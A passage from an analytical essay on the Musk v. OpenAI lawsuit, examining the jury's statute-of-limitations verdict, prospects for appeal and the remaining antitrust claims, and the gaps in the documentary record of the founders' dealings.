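The jurors found that Musk sued too late, so they did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether the defendants broke it or whether they unjustly enriched themselves. MLex is therefore wrong to describe the verdict as a finding that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman "did not breach" the trust. Savitt acknowledged that the decision did not settle whether his clients had stayed true to the mission.

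Musk misread the verdict in the other direction. In a post that The Decoder (2026) quotes, he called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, so that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The jurors could find his claim late without believing it was true, because they only had to conclude that he knew enough, or should have known enough, to bring it earlier.

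According to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026), the jurors concluded that Musk had enough information years before he sued. That makes it hard to argue that OpenAI built its for-profit in secret. But the verdict does not bear on whether Altman was sincere in September 2017 when he wrote that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit, or on what Brockman intended when he told Musk that November that they would raise money for it. The founders may have misled Musk in 2017 even if he had learned enough by 2020 to sue.

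### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party can normally appeal only after the trial judge has dealt with every claim, so Molo planned to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal while other claims were still pending.

She suggested that the appeal would be difficult because when Musk's time ran out was a question of fact, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn such findings. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, also thought an appeal on this ground would rarely be possible (*He Took Too Long*, Syracuse University College of Law). Subburam (2026) was less certain in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*. He used an AI-assisted process to draft a motion for each side and thought both read as strong. This shows that Musk has respectable arguments,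 but an appeal court would need a reason to reject the judge's finding as well as a plausible alternative to it.

The spring trial did not cover Musk's antitrust claims. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported in late May that his lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase in the trial court. In July he won an order that could lead to the court considering those claims, according to Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. They thought the claims' prospects were unclear because Gonzalez Rogers had been sceptical. She had already dismissed the racketeering claims for good in August 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

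In the same order she let OpenAI pursue its counterclaims. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025), OpenAI accuses Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign" in court and in the media, and of making a sham offer for its assets. The counterclaims were unresolved when the trial ended. They concern events of 2023 to 2025, so even a full hearing would probably add little about the founding.

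### What no release supplies

The largest gap in the public record is what Musk and Altman said to each other about OpenAI in the years that decided the case. Between December 2018 and October 2022, six of the exchanges on Field's list about OpenAI's plans or money ended with the two men agreeing to talk, or with one of them asking to. After Musk rated OpenAI's chances at 0%, they arranged to meet in Puerto Rico later that week. They agreed to speak by phone the day before the partnership's announcement, and Altman asked for another conversation in April 2019 about Microsoft. They planned two more in October 2020 and one after the "bait and switch" text. Field's list, last updated on 30 April, includes no notes of any of these conversations.

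The founders sometimes deliberately kept a subject out of writing. In his progress report of 17 December 2018, Altman declined to discuss fundraising by email and offered to talk about it instead. He had been designing the capped-profit company for most of that year, and OpenAI announced it less than three months later. A full answer would have shown what he expected from donors and investors, and how openly he told Musk about both. People have ordinary reasons for keeping a negotiation out of email, such as protecting an investor's confidentiality, so the omission is not evidence that he was hiding something from Musk.

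The record of 2017 has similar gaps. Brockman took notes of some calls and meetings, but nobody has published notes of the July conversation in which he, Sutskever and Musk agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be right. The late-August meeting about shares is known mainly from testimony given in 2026. OpenAI's published version of Brockman's account of what he told Musk on 6 November omits part of the middle.

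The record also lacks privileged documents, because a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer to get legal advice normally stay out of discovery. Moving a charity's staff and research into a partnership takes a great deal of legal work, so some of the frankest discussion of what the charity should receive in return is probably privileged.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers also closed a hearing to the public on 13 April 2026 without giving a reason, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026).

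Each side could obtain only what it requested and the court allowed. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* case summaries show that the worst disputes over documents and witnesses in 2025 concerned recent events. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over planning documents about its restructuring, and refused it further discovery about Musk's offer for the company. Musk's process servers and investigators tried 11 times to deliver a subpoena to a former executive who had briefly been interim chief executive. Another dispute concerned the limits a co-founder had placed on a second deposition. A lawyer had more to gain from these subjects than from asking, for example, how much each donor might have given in 2018.

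Brockman's journal gives a lopsided picture of the founders because no comparable journal by Musk, Altman or Sutskever has become public. Brockman looks like the founder who thought most about money and about getting rid of Musk, but he may just have been the one who wrote such thoughts down. In February 2026, OpenAI opposed a request for the journal from authors and newspapers suing it over copyright, calling the demand a "severe invasion of privacy".

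The record contains almost nothing from the donors themselves. Karnofsky's objection to the for-profit appears only in Zilis's report of what Altman, who was trying to raise the money, told her. OpenAI redacted the names of other possible donors from the emails it published. Without the donors' side of the correspondence, it is impossible to tell how many refused OpenAI, how many it never asked, and how many would have given more if the founders had ruled out selling shares.
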